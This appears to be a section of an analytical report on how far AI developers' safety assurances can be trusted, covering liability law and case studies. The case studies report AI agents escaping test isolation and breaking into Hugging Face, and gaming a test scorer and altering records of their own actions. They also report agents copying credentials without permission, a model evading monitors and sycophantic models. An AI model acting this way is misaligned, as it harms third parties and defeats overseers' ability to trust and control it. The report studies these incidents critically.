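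## Finding out what a false assurance would cost

Regulators, courts and shareholders can sometimes penalize a developer for a false assurance, while an evaluator who contradicts the developer can usually only embarrass it. A legal penalty makes a false assurance more expensive but leaves a true one almost free, as a costly signal requires. How well this works depends on whether anyone could prove the assurance false and how the penalty compares with what the company gained by publishing it.

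### State and European laws on AI safety statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest AI models to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also follow their own safety frameworks and must not mislead anyone about whether they do. Only these larger developers face the bill's penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

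SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A false claim about how a chatbot responds to suicidal users would normally fall outside the law, even if it caused great harm.

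The ban has an exception for statements that were "made in good faith" and also "reasonable under the circumstances". Executives who hide a bad result cannot use it, but a developer whose tests missed the danger can, unless a court decides that relying on those tests was unreasonable. SB 53 therefore mainly affects the misreport rate. If tests miss 30% of dangerous models, and the prior and false-alarm rate are the same as in the earlier examples, cutting the misreport rate from 20% to 5% lowers a reader's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous, after reading the reassuring sentence, only from 10.4% to 8.1%.

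Someone also has to discover the falsehood. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. However, a company may not retaliate against staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation to the Attorney General, and a large developer must give those staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. Developers must also keep the full version of any redacted document for five years, so an investigator should be able to see what they removed.

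In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It said its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

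If a court accepted that answer, a company could benefit from writing a vague framework. The accusation at least made OpenAI explain publicly how it interprets its own rule, and readers can hold it to that interpretation next time.

New York's RAISE Act contains a similar ban, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act, but it creates a state office to evaluate large developers, according to the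 same firm's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. That office could do some of the checking that California's law lacks.

The European Union relies more on documents that the public does not see. Companies that sign the code of practice accompanying its AI Act send regulators a Model Report before they put one of the most capable models on the market. They must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe their safety margins and name foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. An outsider would learn a great deal from such a report, but companies have to publish at most a summary.

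Under Article 101 of the Act, the European Commission can fine a company that breaks its duties under the Act or gives misleading information in reply to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to show only negligence, so a careless company could not escape a fine by proving that it believed what it wrote.

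### Safety claims under consumer law

US consumer law covers a much wider range of statements. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

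Companies also need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. A company that runs the test only after making the claim has broken this rule, even if the test supports the claim. How much evidence it needs depends partly on the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting the evidence and what experts in the field would expect. If the company refers to specific evidence, as in "tests prove", it must have at least that evidence.

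This rule affects both the miss rate and the misreport rate. A company needs a test with the stated result to claim "Our filters blocked 99% of attempted jailbreaks", but it needs no evidence to say "We care deeply about safety", because nobody could measure that. "Catastrophic risk is low" falls somewhere between the two. A company could argue that it is an opinion, but if the FTC treated it as an objective claim, the agency could reasonably expect strong evidence because the potential harm is so large.

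The FTC would also have to connect the claim to consumers. Brinsa points out that words such as "sandboxed" or "monitored" may be harmless in one setting but a testable product claim in another, such as a sales presentation to a business. A company that copies a verdict from its system card into its advertising therefore takes on more legal risk than one that publishes it only in the card.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. It obtains an order forbidding the conduct, and the company faces penalties if it breaks that order. In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges about its privacy promises without a fine. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

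CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the FTC opened its investigation in summer 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. Curi's (2026) *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* reported that on 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, covering security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Curi's source said the FTC also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

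The request for marketing materials suggests an interest in what the companies told customers, but the FTC has not announced a deception case. When Brinsa wrote in early October, the FTC had not disclosed which products or period it was examining, or whether it was considering deception, unfairness or both. A week later, the agency confirmed the subpoenas but declined further comment, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation gives readers little reason yet to change their estimate of either company's honesty, because opening an investigation does not establish wrongdoing.

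A regulator may now read the companies' internal records, including any email in which a safety team says a test was too weak to support the verdict. METR may also have to hand over material, since the FTC plans to request information from it.

States can also use their own consumer laws, and such claims do not need to involve a catastrophe. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

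### What shareholders can sue over

Investors can sue a company that misled them, and their losses may be far larger than any penalty in the AI laws. However, American courts usually dismiss claims over "puffery", meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer that had advertised its commitment to integrity and compliance before regulators found serious failings. A federal appeals court rejected the claim and called statements in the insurer's code of ethics a textbook example of puffery. Courts would probably treat a developer's "we are committed to safety" the same way.

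An opinion has less legal protection if it implies facts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. The belief may be sincere, but investors would assume that the company had made a proper inquiry. "We believe the risk is low" could mislead investors in the same way if the company had barely tested the model, or had left out a result that undermined the opinion.

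A 1995 federal law protects many of a company's forward-looking statements, such as predictions, if the company adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. The law does not apply to a company's first public sale of shares, but a similar doctrine developed by judges may. Neither the law nor the doctrine protects false statements about the present.

Two rulings from the same federal appeals court show when a risk warning fails to protect a company from shareholder claims. In March 2018, Google discovered a software flaw that had exposed private data on its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports stating that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021, the court allowed shareholders' claims over those reports to proceed, because describing a risk as something that might happen can mislead investors if it has already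 happened. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

Facebook had warned that other companies might misuse its users' data, although it knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Facebook argued that the warning concerned future harm to its business. The appeals court let the main claims proceed in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, so the 2023 ruling stands in the appeals court's region, which includes California.

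These rulings suggest that readers can test any developer's warnings by checking whether each event that "could" or "may" happen already has. A card that warns that a model "could" evade monitoring deserves less trust if the company had already recorded the model doing so and left that out.

### Anthropic's prospectus and its safety reports

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a company files before first selling shares to the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that the prospectus's risk section contained 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that risks took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's.

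The prospectus gives a noticeably darker account than Anthropic's safety documents, as the table shows.

| Subject | Safety documents | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Overall danger | Catastrophic risks from Claude Opus 4.8 "remain low" | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Hidden misbehaviour | Claude Mythos Preview is not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence about it | Models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, so the ability to measure alignment "may decline" |
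| Speed of AI research | AI was speeding it up, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Anthropic may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |

The quotations about existential risk and measuring alignment come from *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The warning about acceleration comes from *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026). Anthropic published its judgement on Mythos Preview in April.

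None of these pairs is a direct contradiction. The safety documents describe particular models at a particular time, while much of the prospectus concerns future models and other companies' systems. The April document also reported that earlier versions of Mythos Preview had actively hidden their behaviour in rare cases, so Anthropic did not make that admission only to investors.

The company also has different incentives in the two documents. It gains by reassuring customers in a system card, but in a prospectus it gains protection from lawsuits by warning about everything, so readers may learn little from a frightening "could" about how likely Anthropic thinks the event is. Sentences about the present are the most useful. Anthropic had little commercial reason to tell investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and it could face a lawsuit if it had invented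 this. That sentence therefore deserves more weight than the one about human extinction, and it is a reason to question any later assurance that relies on alignment tests.

Commentators disagree about whether the prospectus is alarming or bland. Nolan calls it perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays down the danger "quite a lot", mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Both can be right, because Nolan compares Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz compares it with what its own people have said. Shortly before the filing, the publication The State of AI quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the decade above 10% and wrote that the company did not yet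 have a plan to align superintelligence.

A prospectus is also written for people who might lose money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public. Investors need to know that an AI disaster could cost more than the whole insurance industry can cover, as Anthropic warned, while a hospital that uses Claude needs to know how often the safeguards fail.

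In its prospectus, SpaceX warned investors of "heightened risks" from Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode, including exploitative imagery and misinformation. The framework assessment in xAI's Grok 4.20 model card covered weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation instead. Someone deciding whether to let teenagers use Grok would have learned more from the warnings to investors than from a statement that weapons risk was acceptable.

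### Comparing the penalty with the gain

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. The table shows how long the company took, at that rate, to bring in revenue equal to each maximum penalty.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
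| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million per repeat violation | 24 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue | 11 days of the previous year's revenue |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Usually no fine for a first violation | None |

Suppose a misleading assurance lets a company of this size release a model two weeks early, and the model raises revenue during that time by 5%, or about $128 million. At the 11% operating margin Mowshowitz reports, the extra profit is about $14 million, though it could be closer to $128 million if the new customers cost little to serve. A $1 million penalty would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught.

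California might be able to count each misleading document as a separate violation, since SB 53 does not define how to count violations. But even 100 violations would cost Anthropic only about 13 hours of revenue.

The European fine could deter a company from giving a false assurance. If the company's revenue in the previous year was $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. A company that cared only about money would be deterred if it expected at least a 2% chance of paying the full fine, based on the lower estimate of its gain, or at least a 21% chance, based on the higher one. However, the maximum depends on the previous year's revenue, so it lags behind current revenue for a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

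Shareholders' claims could be larger still. If a company sold $50 billion of shares in a public offering and the price fell by 20% when investors learned that its prospectus was false, they could claim up to $10 billion, which is 10,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. Shareholders suing over a misstatement in a prospectus don't have to prove that the company lied on purpose, but they can recover money only if the truth lowers the share price. A dangerous flaw that investors ignore, or that makes the model look more powerful, might therefore cost the company nothing.

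The state penalties are therefore too small to make Anthropic's assurances much more credible by themselves. SB 53 is more likely to influence what a developer writes through the other effects of a lawsuit. A lawsuit would expose the developer's internal records, and a finding that it lied about catastrophic risk would frighten customers and investors. Both effects depend on the Attorney General being willing to bring a case.

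### Whether liability makes assurances vaguer

A company that can be punished for false statements may make fewer statements that could be false. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the law gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, since silence in interviews and posts is safer. SB 53 limits this in system cards by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results with each new model. But the law does not set a minimum level of detail, so a developer could try to satisfy it with a few general sentences.

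Evidence from company reports is more encouraging than this argument suggests. In *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), Nelson and Pritchard compared the risk warnings of firms that were more and less likely to face shareholder lawsuits. When warnings were voluntary, the firms more likely to be sued disclosed more risks, changed the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. Their warnings also revealed more about how risky the firms were. After the SEC made the warnings compulsory in 2005, the other firms' warnings improved and the gap narrowed.

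Courts and regulators may still reward padding. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) examined how judges and the SEC assessed firms' risk warnings, and found that longer warnings with more boilerplate were less likely to be judged inadequate. A lawyer who knew this would advise a company to add a generic paragraph rather than risk leaving something out. The two studies are compatible, since the threat of a lawsuit can make a firm disclose more real information and also bury it in more text.

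Both studies concern warnings, which protect a company from lawsuits, whereas assurances expose it to them, so the effect on assurances could well be worse. If a company writes "our safeguards stopped 98% of attacks", a plaintiff can try to disprove the figure. If it writes "our safeguards are robust", it can defend the claim as puffery. The law thus encourages detailed warnings and vague assurances, and a reader will often learn more from the caveats in a system card than from its overall conclusion.

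Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring assurances to include specifics such as test scores, cut-offs and the conditions under which the verdict would change. The EU's Model Reports already come close, though the public cannot read them in full. A business choosing a supplier can already ask the developer to make the assurance a contractual warranty, with compensation if it proves false. A developer may have good reasons to refuse an unlimited promise about catastrophic risk. But if it also refuses to guarantee something narrow, such as that the monitoring described in the card runs on the product the customer is buying, the customer should trust that part of the card less.

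## Checking the record of past assurances

A penalty for false assurances works only if someone can show that an assurance was false, which is often hard even after a serious accident. The developer may have described its tests accurately and still left readers with the wrong idea, or the accident may have involved a model that the assurance never covered. To check an assurance, a reader therefore needs to know its exact wording and date, what happened afterwards, and who discovered it.

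### GPT-5.6 and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card on 9 July 2026. It wrote in the opening summary that the two larger models, Sol and Terra, could find software flaws and build pieces of attacks, but that neither had managed "autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in the company's cybersecurity tests. By then, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test had begun to get around the controls on their test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

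The card lists only one test, VulnLMP, for the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI gave Sol the source code of widely used, well-protected programs, including browsers, and had it search for flaws for days at a time, following many leads in parallel. A crash counted only as a lead. To get credit for more, Sol had to produce evidence that a separate checking system could confirm.

Sol found credible flaws and sometimes gained partial control of a program. With one flaw, it got further than GPT-5.5, which had only managed to cause crashes. But it never built a complete attack, and OpenAI thought Sol's main weakness was judging which leads were worth pursuing.

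This is fairly good evidence that Sol could not write complete exploits for such programs, especially since OpenAI supervised and redirected some of the searches, which should have helped Sol. But VulnLMP did not test the other way a model can reach Critical, which is to carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

The closest evidence in the card came from the UK's AI Security Institute. Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts. On a second, better-defended network, it reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts but never finished. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks if it already had access and someone told it to attack. It also warned that real networks are larger and more complex than its simulations.

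OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the break-in to a different model, an internal research model. That model was comparable in scale to Sol, and OpenAI had never intended to release it. OpenAI's technical report describes a smaller role for Sol. One Sol agent reused an exploit that other agents had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but its attempts to get further failed. Others copied or read small amounts of private data.

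OpenAI's sentence was therefore true within its stated conditions. It covered Sol and Terra, and OpenAI's account does not describe either of them carrying out a whole attack alone. But anyone who used the sentence to judge what OpenAI's models could do that week was badly wrong, because the company already had a much more capable model of similar size, which the card did not cover.

The card did contain a better warning. OpenAI reported that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users wanted, though it called the rates low. In one example, Sol searched hidden stores of login credentials and copied some to another machine without permission. A low rate may reassure someone who runs one agent, but a company that runs 100,000 can expect 100 serious incidents if one agent in a thousand misbehaves.

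### What OpenAI knew when it published the card

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble before 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes two, and OpenAI's technical report gives the full sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents using the internet when they should not have access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, but on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
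| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of a shared service in OpenAI's research network |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 9 July | OpenAI publishes the GPT-5.6 card |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own models were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

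On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about its models' part in the break-in until a week after it happened.

The attack had not yet happened on 9 July, so OpenAI could not have reported it then. But some of its staff already had evidence that agents under test could take over real systems, at least inside the company. OpenAI later said that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood how significant the agents' activity was, and acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

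This makes the case more relevant to the miss rate than to the misreport rate. Employees and monitoring tools detected a good deal, but the company still did not reach the right conclusion. A reader estimating m should therefore allow for poor communication inside the developer as well as for tests that fail to detect a danger.

### Whether OpenAI had already built a Critical model

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, critics argued that the internal model had crossed the Critical threshold. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted three of them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the model appeared to meet the definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, agreed because the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network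 argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

The critics have a good case under the part of the definition about new attack strategies. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. They chose the target and worked out how to get in while trying to do well on a test, so they had even less direction than the definition allows.

The case is weaker on two other points. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target, and that the definition concerns what one model can do, whereas this attack involved hundreds of agents, some of them with far more computing effort than customers can use. The other part of the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and Johnson himself noted that the flaws in this attack may not have included the most severe kind.

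OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson promised a technical report, which OpenAI published on 26 August. In the accompanying post, the company called the incident a "warning shot" but gave no rating for the internal model.

By then OpenAI had stopped all training and use of that model and locked away its weights, so a Critical label might have changed little about how the company treated it. The label would have mattered more to outsiders, who would have learned how OpenAI interprets its own definition when no product was waiting for release.

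The break-in also weakened OpenAI's defence in the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had argued that the disputed safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. In July, Johnson argued that the model behind the break-in could clearly do this, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it had not extended its production safeguards to all internal evaluations.

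In *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card dated 6 August for updated versions of the public models Sol and Luna, OpenAI kept both models' High rating in cybersecurity and relied on the same safeguards as in July. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and on 1 September it decided that Astra met the definition of Critical.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, describes the model as the company's first to reach the Critical level. Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI had assured readers that none of the GPT-5.6 models was Critical. The July assurance may have been right about those models, but by early September it was out of date as a guide to OpenAI's products.

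### OpenAI's explanations after the break-in

Companies also give assurances after an accident, when they explain what went wrong and how serious it was, and these deserve the same checks. OpenAI made the first three statements below in its announcement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) and the fourth when it first warned about Astra.

| Date | OpenAI's statement | What OpenAI's later reports added |
|---|---|---|
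| 21 July | Its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" | Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days earlier |
| 21 July | Its benchmarks run in a "highly isolated environment" | Staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May |
| 21 July | The models wanted to obtain the test's solutions | Most of the agents already had the answers |
| 7 August | Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face" | A different model from Astra's family had taken control of some of OpenAI's own systems |

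The first statement is true but misleading. OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alert on 19 July, but the alert came from a second, separate round of activity inside OpenAI's own network, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI linked the two only after it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and compared findings with Hugging Face. Without the second round of activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover the attack.

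"Highly isolated" described how OpenAI had designed the environment, but the rest of the same announcement showed that the environment was not highly isolated in practice. Readers can check any system card for this difference between how a safeguard was designed and how well it worked. "We restrict network access" describes only what a company has set up, so readers also need a statement such as "the model did not reach the internet during testing" to know whether the restriction worked.

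The statement about Astra was true within its stated conditions. OpenAI later explained that the related model had been trained differently after the stage the two shared, so it may have behaved quite differently. Still, a customer considering Astra would probably have wanted to know that a closely related model had taken over parts of its developer's network three weeks earlier.

Outside researchers helped correct the account of why the models attacked Hugging Face. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research studied the events of 7 to 13 July, using about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. According to Forlini, they concluded that the agents could already produce the answers but treated rejection by the test's automated scorer as a risk. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they also tried to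 alter records of their own actions. OpenAI's account in August was similar.

The correction makes the incident more worrying, because a model that tries to hide how it stole the answers to a test is not only cheating but also undermining the evidence people use to judge it. METR and Redwood could not correct everything, because their review did not cover the missed warnings in May and June. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions the company gave the agents.

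The investigation also changed what OpenAI could claim about its training. In a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. OpenAI found that the training had reinforced this behaviour. In one case, an agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received a high reward. OpenAI had meant to reward the agent for doing the task but could not tell how the agent had got the result.

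OpenAI had some evidence for its belief that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. In later tests, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

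The monitoring result is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitors for the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident, an advantage it will not have next time. The result also may not apply to newer models. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

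### Test machines, flattery and Grok

Other companies found similar problems once they looked. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that test machines it had described to its models as offline were connected to the internet. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta announced in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

In Anthropic's case, the company had made the false statement to its own models, which changes what readers of system cards can conclude from the test. A model that believes it is offline may mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise. Its attack would then be good evidence of what it can do, but poor evidence of whether it would knowingly attack a real company.

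Anthropic also gave such incidents as its reason for raising its rating for misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Its earlier "very low" ratings deserve more suspicion because Anthropic made them before it knew about the problem.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story on the congressman's website, reports that an independent testing company had misconfigured its system, which let a Meta model reach the internet and hack a third party. Outside testing gives readers a second opinion, but it also requires another organisation to contain the model.

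In an older case, a model passed its tests and still failed in an obvious way. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI had said the update improved the model's personality and usefulness, but had made no specific promise about flattery.

OpenAI published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. Its standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over their impressions. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

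If OpenAI had written that the update passed its safety checks, the statement would have been true but misleading. Users discovered the problem within days because anyone could see it in an ordinary conversation. Slightly worse medical advice or subtle flaws in code would have been much harder to notice, so outsiders can't infer from this case how quickly the public would find other faults.

xAI gave a more specific assurance in May 2025, after its chatbot Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. It promised new checks so that employees could not change them without review, along with a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

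On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in public posts. xAI blamed a software update that had been active for 16 hours. Users noticed the problem.

xAI may have kept its promise about reviews, because a company can review a bad change and approve it. The monitoring promise looks worse, since a team watching Grok around the clock should have needed far less than 16 hours to notice posts that users were already sharing. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI failed to set up the team or the team failed to act. The monitoring promise would have been more useful if xAI had committed to a time limit for shutting the bot down.

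### Assurances that held

Assurances that turn out to be right attract little attention, and it is often hard to know that they were right. Some later evidence supports OpenAI's claim that Sol was below Critical. In its September assessment, OpenAI tested Sol and Astra on 20 serious browser flaws that had only recently become public. Astra took full control far more often than Sol. This supports the July verdict that Sol fell short in writing exploits, but it has no bearing on the dispute about the internal model.

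Meta concluded in 2024 that the models it tested were unlikely to disrupt cybersecurity. That conclusion was probably right too, despite the weak elicitation. A reader who counted this as a success for Meta's testing would trust the company's next result too much.

Some precautions now look excessive. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November and reported finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was far weaker than the free chatbots released a few years later.

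The stricter biology safeguards of 2025 may also have been premature, because Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit to novices from models of that period. But their trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the developers were also worried about people more skilled than the participants.

OpenAI's August update may be a smaller example of a false alarm. The new version of Sol scored 0.901 on a test of conversations about self-harm, compared with 0.967 for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it anyway because it had seen no increase in bad responses during trials with real users. If that remains true, the test overstated the problem. But the test used difficult conversations chosen to provoke failures, and an ordinary trial may include too few of these to show a difference.

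A precaution can also be sensible even if nothing would have gone wrong without it. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and a delay that costs $1 billion would prevent it. The delay prevents $5 billion in damage on average, but it will look like a waste of money 95% of the time.

Successful safeguards create a similar problem, because they remove the evidence that they were necessary. If filters stop every attacker, the public sees no attacks and may conclude that the company was too cautious. To judge whether it was, outsiders would need to know how many serious attempts the filters blocked and how many of those would otherwise have succeeded.

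### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

Most of the cases above are known because something went wrong in public or because a company investigated itself. They are not a random sample, so they show how assurances can fail but not how often they do.

Suppose developers publish 200 assurances, and outsiders later find that five were false. If outsiders discover half of all false assurances, the true number is about ten, or 5%. If they discover only one in eight, it is about 40, or 20%. Outsiders would see the same five failures in both cases. Dividing five by 200 gives 2.5%, which is too low in either case, while someone who reads only about the five failures may think most assurances are worthless.

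The share of false assurances that outsiders discover also depends on the type of failure. Hugging Face's security team noticed the intruder, and Grok posted its remarks where millions of people could read them. But if a model could help a biologist make a weapon, a biologist who wants to make one might never use it. The developer's assurance would still be false, but nobody would have a reason to add it to the list.

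Differences in openness make companies even harder to compare. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the break-in and gave outsiders transcripts, so its failures are unusually well documented. A developer that monitored its models less, or kept its findings private, would have fewer published incidents and might be more dangerous. Simply counting published incidents would penalise the companies that look for problems.

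To estimate q, the chance that a developer publishes the reassuring sentence about a dangerous model, a reader needs to know how often developers warned people as well as how often they gave false assurances. If outsiders established that ten models had been past a threshold, and that developers had reassured the public about three and warned it about seven, q would be about 30%. Without the number of warnings, even a complete list of the three false assurances could be consistent with almost any value of q.

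A better method would be to choose assurances on the day developers publish them, record exactly what would make each one false, and check them all after the same length of time. With only about a dozen companies publishing frameworks, the results would be rough. If a researcher followed 12 assurances for a year and all of them held, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at the same 95% confidence level as the rule of three. It could be higher still if some failures went undiscovered.

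Developers could do much more with their own data. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had Sol write new replies to past ChatGPT conversations and used them to forecast how often the model would give various kinds of bad answers. For example, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. It also expected replies with forbidden sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI can compare each forecast with the actual rate after release, and could publish the results.

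OpenAI has tested the method on GPT-5.5 by comparing simulated conversations with real ones. The simulated rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published in GPT-5.5's card, because it had changed its methods since then. It plans to make such checks possible in future cards. If it does, readers will be able to see how accurate its past forecasts were for common problems, though not for rare catastrophes.

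### What employees told Axios

Employees can know about failures that have not reached the public. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published on 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

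This does not directly contradict the companies' system cards, which cover the models they have released. "Many" employees could mean a few dozen or most of the staff, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But the Hugging Face break-in makes the report harder to dismiss, because the most dangerous model in that case was also one the public had never seen.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Anthropic's answer is a good reason to also ask for assurances about internal models when a company starts using them.

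## Reading three current assurances step by step

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each recently published a sentence that sounds reassuring. Anthropic judged that its model had not crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind's model set off an early warning, which means the company's first tests could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Its staff then used their judgement to rule it out. OpenAI accepted that its model had crossed the threshold and relied on safeguards.

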